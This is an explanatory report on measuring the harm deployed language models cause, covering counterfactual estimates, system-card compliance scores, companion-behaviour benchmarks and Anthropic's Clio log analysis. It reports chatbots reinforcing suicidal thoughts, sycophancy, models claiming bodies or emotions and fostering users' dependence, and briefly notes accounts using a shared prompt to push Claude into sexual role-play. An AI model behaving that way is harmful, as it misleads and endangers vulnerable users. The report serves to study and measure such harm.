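# Measuring the harm that deployed language models cause

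## Realized harm and what it takes to measure it

A language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and writes replies to what people type. Companies offer these models to the public as chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people use for schoolwork, programming, medical questions and companionship. Some users and their families say the chatbots caused harm. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) mention lawsuits that accuse chatbots of reinforcing suicidal thoughts, and press reports of delusions that began or grew worse during conversations with them. They add that these cases do not represent users at large or prove that chatbots caused the harm.

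Different groups use different methods to measure the harm that language models have caused. Developers grade their models' answers and analyse conversation logs. Academics survey users and run trials. Public bodies and volunteers collect incident reports, while hospitals, police forces and courts keep records for their own purposes.

Realized harm is damage that has happened to a person or group, as opposed to damage that could happen. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, makes the same distinction. It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss is therefore a hazard. The paper's list of harms covers injury to health (including mental health), disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights,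 and damage to property, communities or the environment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur. It further distinguishes tangible harm, such as a financial loss, from intangible harm. This matters for counting because outsiders can observe and verify only tangible harm, and the data on intangible harm are noisier.

Studies often measure harm potential or policy violations in place of realized harm. Harm potential refers to features of a conversation that make harm more likely but don't show that it occurred, such as when a user announces a plan to stop taking prescribed tablets and the model praises the plan. A policy violation is an output that breaks the developer's written rules for the model.

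Suppose those rules forbid the model from stating doses and require it to refer people to a pharmacist. A user asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, and the model breaks the rules by giving the figure on the packet. The user takes two tablets and feels better. Another user asks whether ibuprofen helps with back pain. The model correctly says that it can, gives no dose and recommends talking to a pharmacist, which follows every rule. But this user takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and didn't think to mention it. He takes ibuprofen without talking to a pharmacist, and a week later he is in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

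If two users each receive an answer and only one is harmed, the text of the answers won't show which one. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) partly addresses this by having graders rate the likelihood of harm for one described user on a scale from 1 to 7. Generic advice that ignores the user's own constraints gets a 4. These ratings are still judgements of likelihood, since no real person has acted on the advice. Some harms also can't be traced to any single reply. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbots and mental health, lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people, all of which can occur when the chatbot has written nothing overtly unsafe.

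### From the request to the outcome

A language model causes harm in four steps. A person makes a request, the model produces an output, the person believes or does something as a result, and an outcome follows. Between the output and the outcome, the user may ignore the answer, check it, misread it or pass it on to someone else.

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, call a system's immediate outputs its first-order effects. Second-order effects are the longer-term consequences of use, including changes in what people do, and third-order effects are broader changes in society. *Reality Check* argues that benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, measure only first-order effects, and that scores for accuracy or policy violations are hard to apply to anything beyond them. It proposes field tests that run for days or weeks, use random assignment, and observe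 people's behaviour as well as the system's outputs. It is a position paper, and while it argues that a system's outputs may not match the consequences of its use, it does not measure the size of the mismatch.

The methods in use differ in which links they bring into view.

| Method | What researchers can see | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring outputs against a policy | The request and the output | What the user did, and the outcome |
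| Analysing conversation logs | Requests, outputs, and whatever the user types about later events | Everything the user does not type |
| Surveying and following users | Beliefs, behaviour and outcomes, as people report them | Often the conversation; always the same person's life without the model |
| Randomized field studies | Outcomes in groups that differ only by chance and by the model they received | Harms too rare for the number of participants |
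| Incident reports | An outcome that somebody noticed and linked to a model | Unreported cases, and the number of users behind the reported ones |
| Medical, court and crime records | An outcome that a doctor, court or police force wrote down | In most cases, whether a model played any part |

The missing links between a benchmark score and real-world harm can be filled in with rough estimates. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and objected that their makers treat refusal rates and similar scores as if they were real-world outcomes. Halving a toxicity score, for example, does not necessarily halve the harm. They then show how to estimate a loss from a score by multiplying probabilities, using the example of copyright liability for a medium-sized service running GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The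 model fails on 0.6% of the relevant adversarial requests, such requests make up about 1% of traffic, about 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action, the service handles 3.6 million queries a year, and the mean award is about $31,600. Multiplying these figures gives a loss of roughly $14,000 a year, which they report as an order of magnitude, $10,000, and call illustrative.

The benchmark supplies only one of those five numbers. The equivalent calculation for the medicine case would need the share of users who follow the advice and the share who take a blood thinner, and someone would have to measure both. If the share who follow the advice is uncertain by a factor of ten, the final figure is uncertain by at least as much, however carefully the developer graded the outputs.

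### Four things an estimate needs

An estimate of harm needs an outcome defined precisely enough that two people going through the same files would count the same cases. "Admission to hospital with stomach bleeding within thirty days" is one such outcome, whereas "harmed by bad advice" is too vague.

Measuring realized harm also requires data on who used the model, for what and how much. Researchers know surprisingly little about this. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German outpatient clinic, reports that available estimates of the share of people who use chatbots for their mental health range from roughly 25% to 50%. Those estimates come from general-population surveys and from samples of people who already use chatbots. There are hardly any estimates for clinical populations.

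A trial benchmark that Yu and colleagues built around American teenagers shows how much exposure can matter. For scenarios involving a suicide attempt with injury, they estimated a monthly "burden" of potential harm about 14 times as large for gpt-5.6-sol as for claude-sonnet-5, although both models gave inadequate answers at the same rate, 12.5%. The gap comes from the estimated number of monthly interactions, which was 46,200 for gpt-5.6-sol and 2,300 for claude-sonnet-5. Per interaction, the burden was somewhat higher for claude-sonnet-5. Yu and colleagues state that the burden figure is not a count of harmed people.

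The denominator is the number of users or conversations from which the counted cases came. Twenty cases among ten thousand users would be alarming, but twenty among fifty million might be fewer than one would expect without a chatbot. The choice of unit also matters. One harm per 100,000 conversations sounds negligible, but if each person holds 200 conversations a year and no one is harmed twice, it affects about one person in 500 annually.

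Finally, measuring harm requires a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the model, or with a different version of it. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) defines a treatment as harming a person if their outcome is worse than it would have been without the treatment. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. The analyst also has to decide what "without" means, because a person with no chatbot may turn to a search engine, a forum, a doctor or nobody, and each alternative has its own risks.

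With all four in hand, the calculation is short:

excess cases = N × (r1 − r0)

The excess harm a model causes is N × (r1 − r0), where N is the number of people exposed, r1 is their risk of the outcome with the model, and r0 is the risk for the same people without it. In an invented example, a million people use a chatbot, and over a year 5 in every 10,000 of them suffer some defined harm. Without the chatbot, the rate would have been 4 in 10,000. An observer sees 500 cases, but there would have been 400 without the chatbot, so the excess is 1,000,000 × (0.0005 − 0.0004) = 100. A newspaper that reported 500 victims would overstate the excess fivefold, and a company that pointed to the 400 to deny any effect would also be wrong.

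### Confounding and random assignment

The term r0 is the difficult one to estimate. Estimating it from people who do not use the chatbot gives the wrong answer when users and non-users already differ in ways that affect the outcome. This problem is called confounding, where a third factor produces a link between use and outcome.

Loneliness can be that factor in the invented example. Suppose that without any chatbot the yearly risk is 10 in 10,000 for lonely people and 1 in 10,000 for everyone else. Lonely people are drawn to the chatbot, so they make up a third of its users but only a ninth of non-users. The users' risk without the model is then 4 in 10,000, as before, while the non-users' risk is 2 in 10,000. An analyst who compares users with non-users gets 1,000,000 × (0.0005 − 0.0002) = 300 excess cases, three times the true number. Comparing lonely users with lonely non-users, and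 the rest with the rest, would correct the estimate here because loneliness is the only difference between the groups and the analyst has measured it, but real populations differ in ways that no questionnaire covers.

Random assignment also deals with unmeasured differences. Researchers recruit people who are all willing to use the model, give it to a randomly chosen half, and give the other half nothing or another version. Because the choice is random, lonely people end up in both halves in about equal shares, as do people with any other trait. Any difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce must then come from the assignment.

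Two studies in the review by Diel and colleagues show why a correlation between chatbot use and poor mental health may not mean that the chatbot caused harm. Huang and colleagues followed 3,843 adolescents across two points in time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, while dependence did not predict later anxiety and depression. In a randomized trial with 981 participants, the assigned conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse psychosocial outcomes. A survey of the same people would also have found that correlation, and researchers could easily have reported it as harm. Heavier use may have caused some of the difference, but randomization does not rule out other causes here because participants chose how much to use the chatbot.

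Even a flawless trial measures only net harm. The 100 excess cases could mean that the model harmed 100 people and protected nobody, or that it harmed 500 and protected 400 others who would have been harmed without it. Both would produce 500 cases with the model and 400 without. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains that a trial gives the spread of outcomes in each group but cannot show how the same person would have fared both with and without the treatment. The number of people harmed therefore has a range, here 100 to 500, instead of a single value. The net figure may be enough for a regulator comparing two versions of a product, but a court deciding one plaintiff's case needs a different kind of evidence.

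### Users, third parties and society

So far this section has discussed harm to users, who leave the most evidence. There is a conversation, and perhaps a complaint, a survey answer or a medical file. But a model can also harm people who have never used it. When a fraudster uses a model to write letters, the developer's logs may contain the request, but the losses appear in the bank records and police reports of people who have no account with the developer. A survey of users will miss these victims. The denominator, N, also has to be the number of people the letters reached, which can be thousands for a single user.

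Harm to society may produce no individual case. Perset and Aranda include harm to democratic processes in their scheme. They classify it under critical infrastructure in countries that count elections as such, and under harm to communities elsewhere. They also allow for small incidents that add up to a serious one. If false stories lower trust in an election, no individual voter can point to an injury, and the evidence is in turnout figures or repeated opinion polls. Randomizing individuals helps little, because the people without the model live in the same society as the people with it. Researchers have to compare regions or periods instead, which reintroduces confounding because regions and periods differ in many other ways.

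### What researchers knew about frequency in 2026

Public worry has been greatest about mental health. Diel and colleagues published a review of the research in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026. They included 119 papers: 32 conceptual, 29 on chatbots as mental health support, 15 on relying on chatbots for thinking, 36 on dependence and 7 on what the press calls AI psychosis.

Diel and colleagues list 22 types of risk and harm, all drawn from the 32 conceptual papers, which present arguments but no measurements. Thirteen of these papers discuss data security, twelve discuss hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and nine discuss sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user). These counts show how often scholars worry about a problem. Diel and colleagues say it is unclear how often these problems occur and how they affect users.

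The empirical papers do not fill the gap. Of the 29 on mental health support, 18 tested chatbots with invented patients or fixed questions, so they assessed only the chatbots' output. "Harmful impact has not been quantified," Diel and colleagues write of this group. The only survey among the 29 suggests that regular users seldom encounter harmful content. Of the seven papers on psychosis, six are conceptual and one is a benchmark. The strongest evidence concerns thinking and study. In a few experiments, people performed worse on later tasks after handing work to a chatbot, though nobody had yet followed such effects over the long term.

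The review has its own weaknesses. Diel and colleagues searched only for work in English, stopped searching in November 2025, left out papers on benefits and did not grade the quality of the papers they included. They also write that they found no randomized controlled trials, which seems to contradict their own description of one with 981 participants. Regardless of these weaknesses, the missing frequencies are still unknown.

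Others working on the same problem also lacked the data to measure it. In *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, a panel at the National Academy of Medicine discussed it under the heading "Chatbots are Likely Harming People, But We Can't Measure How Much". *Mass media narratives of psychiatric adverse events associated with generative AI chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed press coverage and concluded that systematic research and formal safety monitoring would be needed to establish whether the reported harms match verifiable clinical patterns.

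## Scoring model outputs against a written policy

When a company releases a language model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes how it tested the model and what it found. Many of the figures in these cards are policy compliance scores, meaning the share of outputs that a grader judges to follow a written behaviour policy. Academic groups use the same method in their benchmarks. The method covers requests and outputs, the first two of the four steps that lead to harm.

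### From a policy to a percentage

Testers begin by turning the policy into a rubric for graders that defines each forbidden behaviour, gives examples of outputs that do and do not break the policy, and lists exceptions. Misapplying an exception can change the score by several points. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the new model scores 0.868 on hateful content, compared with 0.943 for its predecessor. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate text that contained disallowed material. Its policies permit such translations, but the test had counted them as failures.

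Next, the testers need prompts. They can write these themselves, have a language model write them, pick difficult cases from past conversations, or draw a random sample of real traffic. To test longer exchanges, they have a second language model play the user, so that each user message responds to what the tested model has just written.

They then run the model and collect its outputs, often in a different setup from the one the public uses. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI tested the model without the system-level safeguards that surround it in the live product. Anthropic leaves out the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives Claude on its website, when it tests how Claude handles messages about suicide. Both companies want to see the model's underlying behaviour. The setup can change the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and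 Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that the safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of them.

People can grade a few hundred outputs. For larger numbers, developers use an LLM judge, which receives the rubric and the output and returns a label. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main label is "not_unsafe", meaning that the output contains nothing the relevant policy forbids. Testers check the judge by comparing its labels with human ones, but humans also disagree with each other. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and agreed 71% to 77% of the time. A judge that always matched one clinician would therefore still disagree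 with another on about a quarter of the responses.

The last step is to divide the number of compliant outputs by the total, counting either conversations or messages. OpenAI grades only the final response in each conversation in its standard tests, but grades every message in its tests with simulated users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, reports a score of 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol on self-harm in these simulated conversations, so about 10% of messages broke the policy. Ten-message conversations would have a 65% chance of containing at least one violation if violations fell at random, but only a 10% chance if they all came from conversations in which every message broke the policy.

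### What the 91% refers to

In October 2025, after updating ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI published scores for conversations about self-harm, psychosis and emotional reliance. On self-harm and suicide, an automated grader judged that 91% of the updated GPT-5's responses complied with the policy, against 77% for the August version. The responses came from a test of more than 1,000 conversations, which OpenAI had picked because they were likely to draw bad responses, and no user was waiting for the replies. The 91% therefore doesn't measure how often ChatGPT complies with the policy in everyday use, or what share of suicidal users it helps.

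OpenAI measured the same update in two other ways. It estimated the change in difficult conversations in live traffic and had clinicians compare the new model with the older GPT-4o. The table converts the test scores into a fall in failures so that all three results can be compared.

| Topic | Compliance on the test set, August to October | Fall in failures on the test set | Estimated fall in live traffic | Fall in responses that clinicians judged undesirable, compared with GPT-4o |
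|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Psychosis and mania | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

Judged by test scores alone, the update improved conversations about psychosis much more than those about suicide, but OpenAI estimated the same improvement for both in live traffic. The clinicians' figures can't resolve this discrepancy because they compare the new model with a different earlier model.

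The 77% also depends on which self-harm test OpenAI ran. In the addendum, published the same day, OpenAI splits self-harm into two tests, one on intent (87.4% in August) and one on instructions (80.5%). Both scores are above 77%, so the 77% can't be an average of them and must come from different conversations or a stricter standard.

### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

Developers use hard prompts because violations are rare in ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the company's harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns. A random sample of 1,000 turns would probably contain no violations, and a model that violated the policy twice as often would probably get the same perfect score. Testers would need about 35,000 turns to expect three violations. A set of conversations that earlier models handled badly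 produces enough failures to compare models, but the score then depends on how difficult the set is. If testers replaced half of the prompts with easy ones, the score would rise without any change in the model.

The April card for GPT-5.5 includes both kinds of figure for harassment. On the challenging prompts, the model complied with the policy in 82.2% of cases, a failure rate of 17.8%. On prompts that resembled ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated potential violations in about 0.056% of turns. The first failure rate is more than 300 times the second. A journalist who reported that ChatGPT harasses people in 18% of conversations would overstate the rate by that factor. The low figure does not show that the model is safe in the hard cases, where some harms may be concentrated.

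To estimate traffic rates before a release, OpenAI takes past conversations with the current model, removes the final reply and has the new model write another. An automated grader then labels the new replies. For the July card, OpenAI used text conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve its models. It checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5, which was already in use, and comparing the result with GPT-5.5's actual replies. The typical error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors in the rarer categories. However, the new model writes only the last reply in each conversation, after earlier replies from the old model, and the user never answers it. The method could therefore miss a model that gradually draws people into a false belief over fifty messages.

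Tests on hard prompts and simulated traffic can rank two models differently. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on the challenging prompts for sexual content (0.948 against 0.944), but the simulation predicted that violations would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns. OpenAI used a lenient threshold for significance and did not correct for testing many categories, so chance may explain the rise. In August, a new model scored 0.901 for compliance on self-harm in hard conversations with simulated users, down from 0.967 for the model that ChatGPT had been using. The drop was statistically significant, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in its online experiments. It released the model and promised to look into the discrepancy.

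Changes to the tests make it hard to compare a model's scores over time. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate and 0.822 on harassment in April. By July OpenAI had merged the two categories, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.000 on the merged test. Updates to the model may also account for part of the rise, since OpenAI retests the latest version each time. The company advises readers not to compare scores across system cards.

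### Companion-like behaviour and disagreement between judges

Rules are harder to write for a chatbot that behaves like a friend or a lover, because one warm reply is usually harmless. Several academic benchmarks attempt it, including two earlier ones that *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) describes. INTIMA, by Kaffee and colleagues, has 368 single prompts, and graders decide whether each reply encourages companionship, keeps a boundary or does neither. Replies that encouraged companionship were the most common. AnthroBench, by Ibrahim and colleagues, uses a simulated user to hold five-turn conversations and measures 14 human-like behaviours. For nine of the 14, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening turn, so a test with single prompts would have missed them.

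CoMPASS adds pressure from the user. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 plays one of four users, such as a recently widowed retiree who opens with small talk. In the control condition, the user never becomes attached to the chatbot. In the other four, the user treats it more and more as a person, declares affection for it, hands decisions over to it, or does all three, and carries on even if the chatbot resists. Testing eight models with four users, five conditions and five repeats produced 800 conversations of up to twelve turns each.

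Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored every reply on seven signals, such as whether the chatbot accepted a role as a substitute for human company. The scale ran from 0 for keeping a boundary to 3 for actively reinforcing the attachment. In Claude Sonnet 4's scores, six of the eight models reinforced the attachment significantly more when the user escalated in all three ways than in the control condition.

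The two judges' overall scores agreed well by the usual measure, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across all 800 conversations, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But their scores led to opposite conclusions in 10 of the 24 comparisons that Singh and colleagues had planned in advance. Much of the 0.80 came from large differences between models, which both judges' scores reflected. The planned comparisons were between conditions within a single model, where the average correlation was only 0.47.

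The judges also used the bottom of the scale differently. Suppose one judge gives a polite deflection 0 and a brief thank-you 1, while the other gives both 1. If a model moves from deflections to thank-yous as the user escalates, the first judge's scores rise and the second's stay the same. This difference is visible only when more than one judge scores the outputs. Because the judges differed, Singh and colleagues rely on the ranking of the eight models, which was the same under both judges, and treat the size of any effect as specific to the judge.

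### "Measuring Risk, Not Harm"

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, apply output scoring to psychological risk and are explicit about what it can't measure. They work at Microsoft and wanted a cheap way to monitor live conversations. Instead of looking for harmed users, they look for eight behaviours of the model:

- claiming to be conscious
- claiming a human life history
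- claiming a body
- claiming emotions
- asking the user to stay because the model needs company
- presenting itself as better than, or a replacement for, human relationships
- promising to agree with the user whatever happens
- helping the user invade someone else's privacy

Each behaviour had to have a plausible path to psychological harm, a definition narrow enough for reliable labelling, and signs that a grader could see in a single reply. For example, the definitions count "My hand is on your back" as claiming a body, but not "I searched the web" if the model did search.

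For training data, Akpinar and colleagues had software generate 700 single prompts and 300 longer scenarios to provoke each behaviour, then ran them on several models. This produced 47,062 usable responses. An LLM judge labelled each response three times for each of the eight behaviours, and the majority label was kept. Only 2.7% of the labels were positive. That figure does not measure how common the behaviours are in real use, because the prompts were designed to provoke them.

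One person then labelled 644 of the responses using the same definitions, and the judge's labels matched 92.4% of that person's. High agreement on a random sample would mean little, because positives are so rare that a judge that always answered "no" would match about 97% of the labels. Akpinar and colleagues therefore chose responses that included more positives, which makes the test harder but means that the 92.4% does not apply to ordinary conversations. Agreement also varied by behaviour, from 83.1% to 98.9%. Because only one person labelled the responses, we cannot tell how often two people would have agreed.

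Calling a judge eight times for every reply is wasteful when nearly all the answers are "no". Akpinar and colleagues make fewer calls by using a two-stage detector, which they call a cascade. In the first stage, a program turns the reply into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, and a simple statistical classifier uses them to estimate how likely each behaviour is. They set the threshold low enough for at least 90% of the true cases in the tuning data to pass. Only the replies that pass go to the LLM judge, and the cascade flags a behaviour only if the classifier and the judge both find it.

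The cascade reached an average precision of 0.86 and recall of 0.76 across the eight behaviours on held-out, human-labelled responses. Roughly 86 of every 100 flags were correct, and the cascade found 76 of every 100 true cases. The judge alone had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.78. The cascade needed 73% fewer judge calls on these responses and 97.1% fewer on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with older OpenAI models, where the behaviours are much rarer.

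The WildChat test also shows how much a rate depends on the detector. In a sample of 10,066 replies, the judge alone flagged 0.4%, the cascade 1.5%, the simple classifier 3.2% and a small neural network 3.8%. The cascade can flag only what the judge confirms, so it should not have flagged more than the judge alone. The judge's answers vary somewhat from call to call, but probably not enough to explain a fourfold difference. Anyone publishing such a rate as a frequency would first have to correct it for the detector's errors.

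The rate of flagged replies also depends on which conversations are scored. In DelusionEval, a collection of conversations that show signs of delusion, the cascade flagged 14.9% of 6,237 replies. Once the model had shown one of the behaviours, it was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as usual to show it again in its next reply, depending on the behaviour. Akpinar and colleagues take this as a reason to add up flags over a whole conversation instead of reacting to each one.

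Akpinar and colleagues do not claim to measure harm, because harm depends on the user's circumstances and may build up over many conversations, and a company's logs do not include what happened to the user. Finding out which patterns of flags predict bad outcomes would require following users over time, which they name as the most important next step. They also warn companies not to treat a flag as evidence that a particular user has come to harm.

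### The case for scoring outputs

The main advantage of scoring outputs is speed. A developer can run thousands of test conversations on a new model without waiting to see how it affects users. A field trial takes weeks and needs volunteers, and no ethics committee would let researchers give suicidal people a model they suspected was dangerous. So for some of the worst outcomes, output tests are the only tests a developer can run before release.

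The developer can also repeat the same test on every version. OpenAI's August test revealed the drop in self-harm compliance while the company could still have withheld the model. Hospital records or a survey could have revealed a problem only after people had used it.

A failed test also points to something the developer can change. If a model tells a lonely woman that it is better company than her friends, the developer can train the model to stop but can't make her less lonely. Some rules are worth enforcing even when breaking them harms nobody. For example, a chatbot that invents a childhood for itself is deceiving its user, and a company may forbid that without proof of injury.

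The easiest way for a model to get a good score is to refuse everything, so developers also check for unnecessary refusals. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless responses and one of the lowest rates of refusing benign requests of any recent model. OpenAI checked whether GPT-6 Astra refused legitimate requests or added needless warnings to its answers.

### Users, their actions and missing rules

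A grader sees a conversation but knows little about the user. If a man on warfarin asks about ibuprofen without mentioning the warfarin, the grader can't distinguish him from anyone else who asks. Anthropic notes that people who write about suicide often have ambiguous intentions. OpenAI adds that signs of risk may be spread across many messages or appear in conversations that otherwise look ordinary, so a grader that reads only one response will miss them.

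Some tests now take account of the user's age. In August OpenAI introduced separate scores for users under 18, with stricter rules on subjects such as eating disorders, so a reply that is acceptable for an adult can fail. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.808 on eating disorders. The rules still don't distinguish between teenagers who have an eating disorder and those who don't.

The score also measures only the reply, not what happens afterwards. A reply that urges a suicidal user to ring a crisis line counts as compliant whether or not he rings. Some people who wanted to talk may even feel dismissed when they receive a phone number, and stop asking for help. Tests with simulated users can't detect these outcomes because a simulated user exists only in the conversation. Studies would need to measure both compliance scores and what happens to people to find out whether one predicts the other.

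Finally, a test can only find violations of rules that somebody has written. When OpenAI released the August 2025 version of GPT-5, this set had no test for emotional reliance or for psychosis and mania. OpenAI wrote both tests for the October update and then ran them on the August version. Its addendum reports scores of 50.7% on emotional reliance and 27.3% on psychosis and mania. The test cases were hard, so the scores don't show how often users received replies that broke the rules. But until the October update, ChatGPT's default model had a serious weakness that none of the existing tests in the set covered.

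## Analysing conversation logs without reading them

Output tests use prompts that testers wrote or picked, whereas conversation logs contain what people actually asked, how the model replied and sometimes what the user later typed about the reply. Developers hold these logs but have reasons not to read them. Users confide medical, legal and business matters, reading the logs can distress reviewers, and people send millions of messages a day. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes an Anthropic system, since renamed Anthropic Insights, in which language models process the conversations and analysts see only descriptions and counts of large groups of them.

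### One conversation in the pipeline

Suppose a woman tells Claude that she keeps the books for a bakery in a small village and that her back hurts. She asks whether ibuprofen would help, and Claude says it can. Eight days later she returns to the same conversation, writes that she has been in hospital with a bleeding stomach, and asks for help with an email to her employer about sick pay.

Clio first extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation. A program computes the simple ones, such as the number of turns. For the others, a small language model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers a question about the transcript. A typical question is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?", which the model must answer in at most two sentences, without names, places or other proper nouns. In this case it might write that the user asked for advice on back pain and help with an email about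 sick pay. That summary omits the bakery and the village, but it also omits the bleeding stomach, which was not part of the request. An analyst looking for such cases would need a different question, such as whether the user reports a bad result after following advice.

A second model then turns the summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. Clio groups the embeddings with a standard method called k-means. K-means starts with k centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because they would help abusers work out how much coordinated activity could go on without showing up as a separate cluster. Each conversation goes into exactly one cluster. Let's say the bookkeeper's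 conversation is grouped with others about emails to employers.

Next, a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 random summaries from each cluster and the 50 nearest ones outside it. It then writes a two-sentence description of the cluster and a title of at most ten words, such as "Draft emails to employers about sick leave". The outside summaries help it write a title that sets the cluster apart from its neighbours.

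Clio can produce thousands of clusters, so it arranges them in a hierarchy. The model proposes broader categories, removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to the category that fits best and renames the categories to match their contents. Clio repeats these steps until the top level has a manageable number of categories. The sick-leave cluster might go under "Write professional correspondence", which might go under "Writing assistance".

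Finally, analysts explore the clusters on a map or in a tree, and can colour them by another facet, such as language. They might see that 900 people wanted help with emails about sick leave, but not that one of them had been in hospital after taking a drug that Claude had said could help.

### Four privacy layers and a test in place of a guarantee

Two of Clio's four privacy layers are instructions to the model to leave out private information, first when it summarizes a conversation and again when it describes a cluster of conversations. Between these steps, Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. In the last layer, a model reads the finished descriptions and removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to cover information about a village of 100 people or a business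 with 15 employees.

Some older privacy methods come with a formal guarantee. K-anonymity, for example, requires every published record to look the same as at least k − 1 others, which is easy to check in a table with fixed columns. Clio publishes free text, which Tamkin and colleagues say makes such guarantees difficult to apply. They instead measured leaks by having a model rate text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and counted text rated 1 or 2 as private. About 10% of raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. They give the sample as 5,000 conversations, although a table in the paper lists 25,000.

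The rating model had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, so its ratings deserve some trust. But the sample came from a single week of ordinary use, so it can't show how well the layers would work against someone trying to defeat them.

### Accuracy and cost

To test the sorting, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio clustered the conversations and then matched each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It placed 94% of them correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful or unethical topics, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the test conversations it wrote and the sorting. In studies of harm, accuracy is likely to be closer to 84% than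 to 94%.

Both tests are easier than real use in one respect, because Clio was given the list of topics and didn't have to discover it. People also checked the pipeline on real conversations and judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The main error was leaving out some requests in long conversations that covered several topics. About 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their cluster.

These figures mostly concern topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the original paper did not validate questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state. The 94% therefore does not measure how well Clio can identify distressed users.

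Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. Extracting facets accounts for $45 of this, because it is the only step in which a model reads every conversation. The estimate uses 2024 prices and assumes an average of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per conversation. Extracting facets from conversations ten times as long would cost about $270. That is still cheap, but the long conversations in which a user might become dependent on a chatbot cost the most to analyse.

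### Finding abuse

Anthropic also uses Clio to enforce its rules. Some abuse is invisible in any single conversation. A single request for search-engine keywords is harmless, but Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for keywords on the same topic. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together, and removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to get Claude to engage in sexual role-play. Staff also used Clio to find accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

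Anthropic also uses Clio for monitoring when it doesn't know what to expect. It ran Clio after releasing a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer, and in the months before that year's US elections. For the elections, a model first picked out conversations related to US politics or voting, and Clio clustered those. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning that its policies prohibit, such as writing campaign material.

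The third use is checking other safety tools. Anthropic's classifiers flag conversations that may break its rules. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude give each conversation in a sample of 500,000 a concern score from 1 to 5, then compared the average score in each cluster with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. The disagreements helped identify the classifiers' mistakes. They had flagged requests for help with CVs and discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

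A correlation between cluster averages can hide disagreement about individual conversations. If the classifiers flagged 30 conversations in a cluster of 1,000 and Claude gave high concern scores to a different 30, the averages would still match. Tamkin and colleagues treat the concern score as the truth in this comparison. Its ranking of 200 conversations agreed well with human ratings (a correlation of 0.84), but the raters were also judging how harmful a conversation looked. In this report's terms, both the concern score and the human ratings measure harm potential or rule-breaking.

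Safety runs have weaker privacy protections. They drop the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and they let staff trace the results back to accounts. A small number of authorized employees can then read flagged conversations. Anthropic says it doesn't ban anyone automatically based on a cluster.

### Limits for measuring harm

The published results cover only people with consumer accounts. Tamkin and colleagues left out Team and Enterprise customers and API users, including companies that build their own products on Claude. If a company builds a companion app or a medical helpline this way, the results count neither its users nor any harm they suffer.

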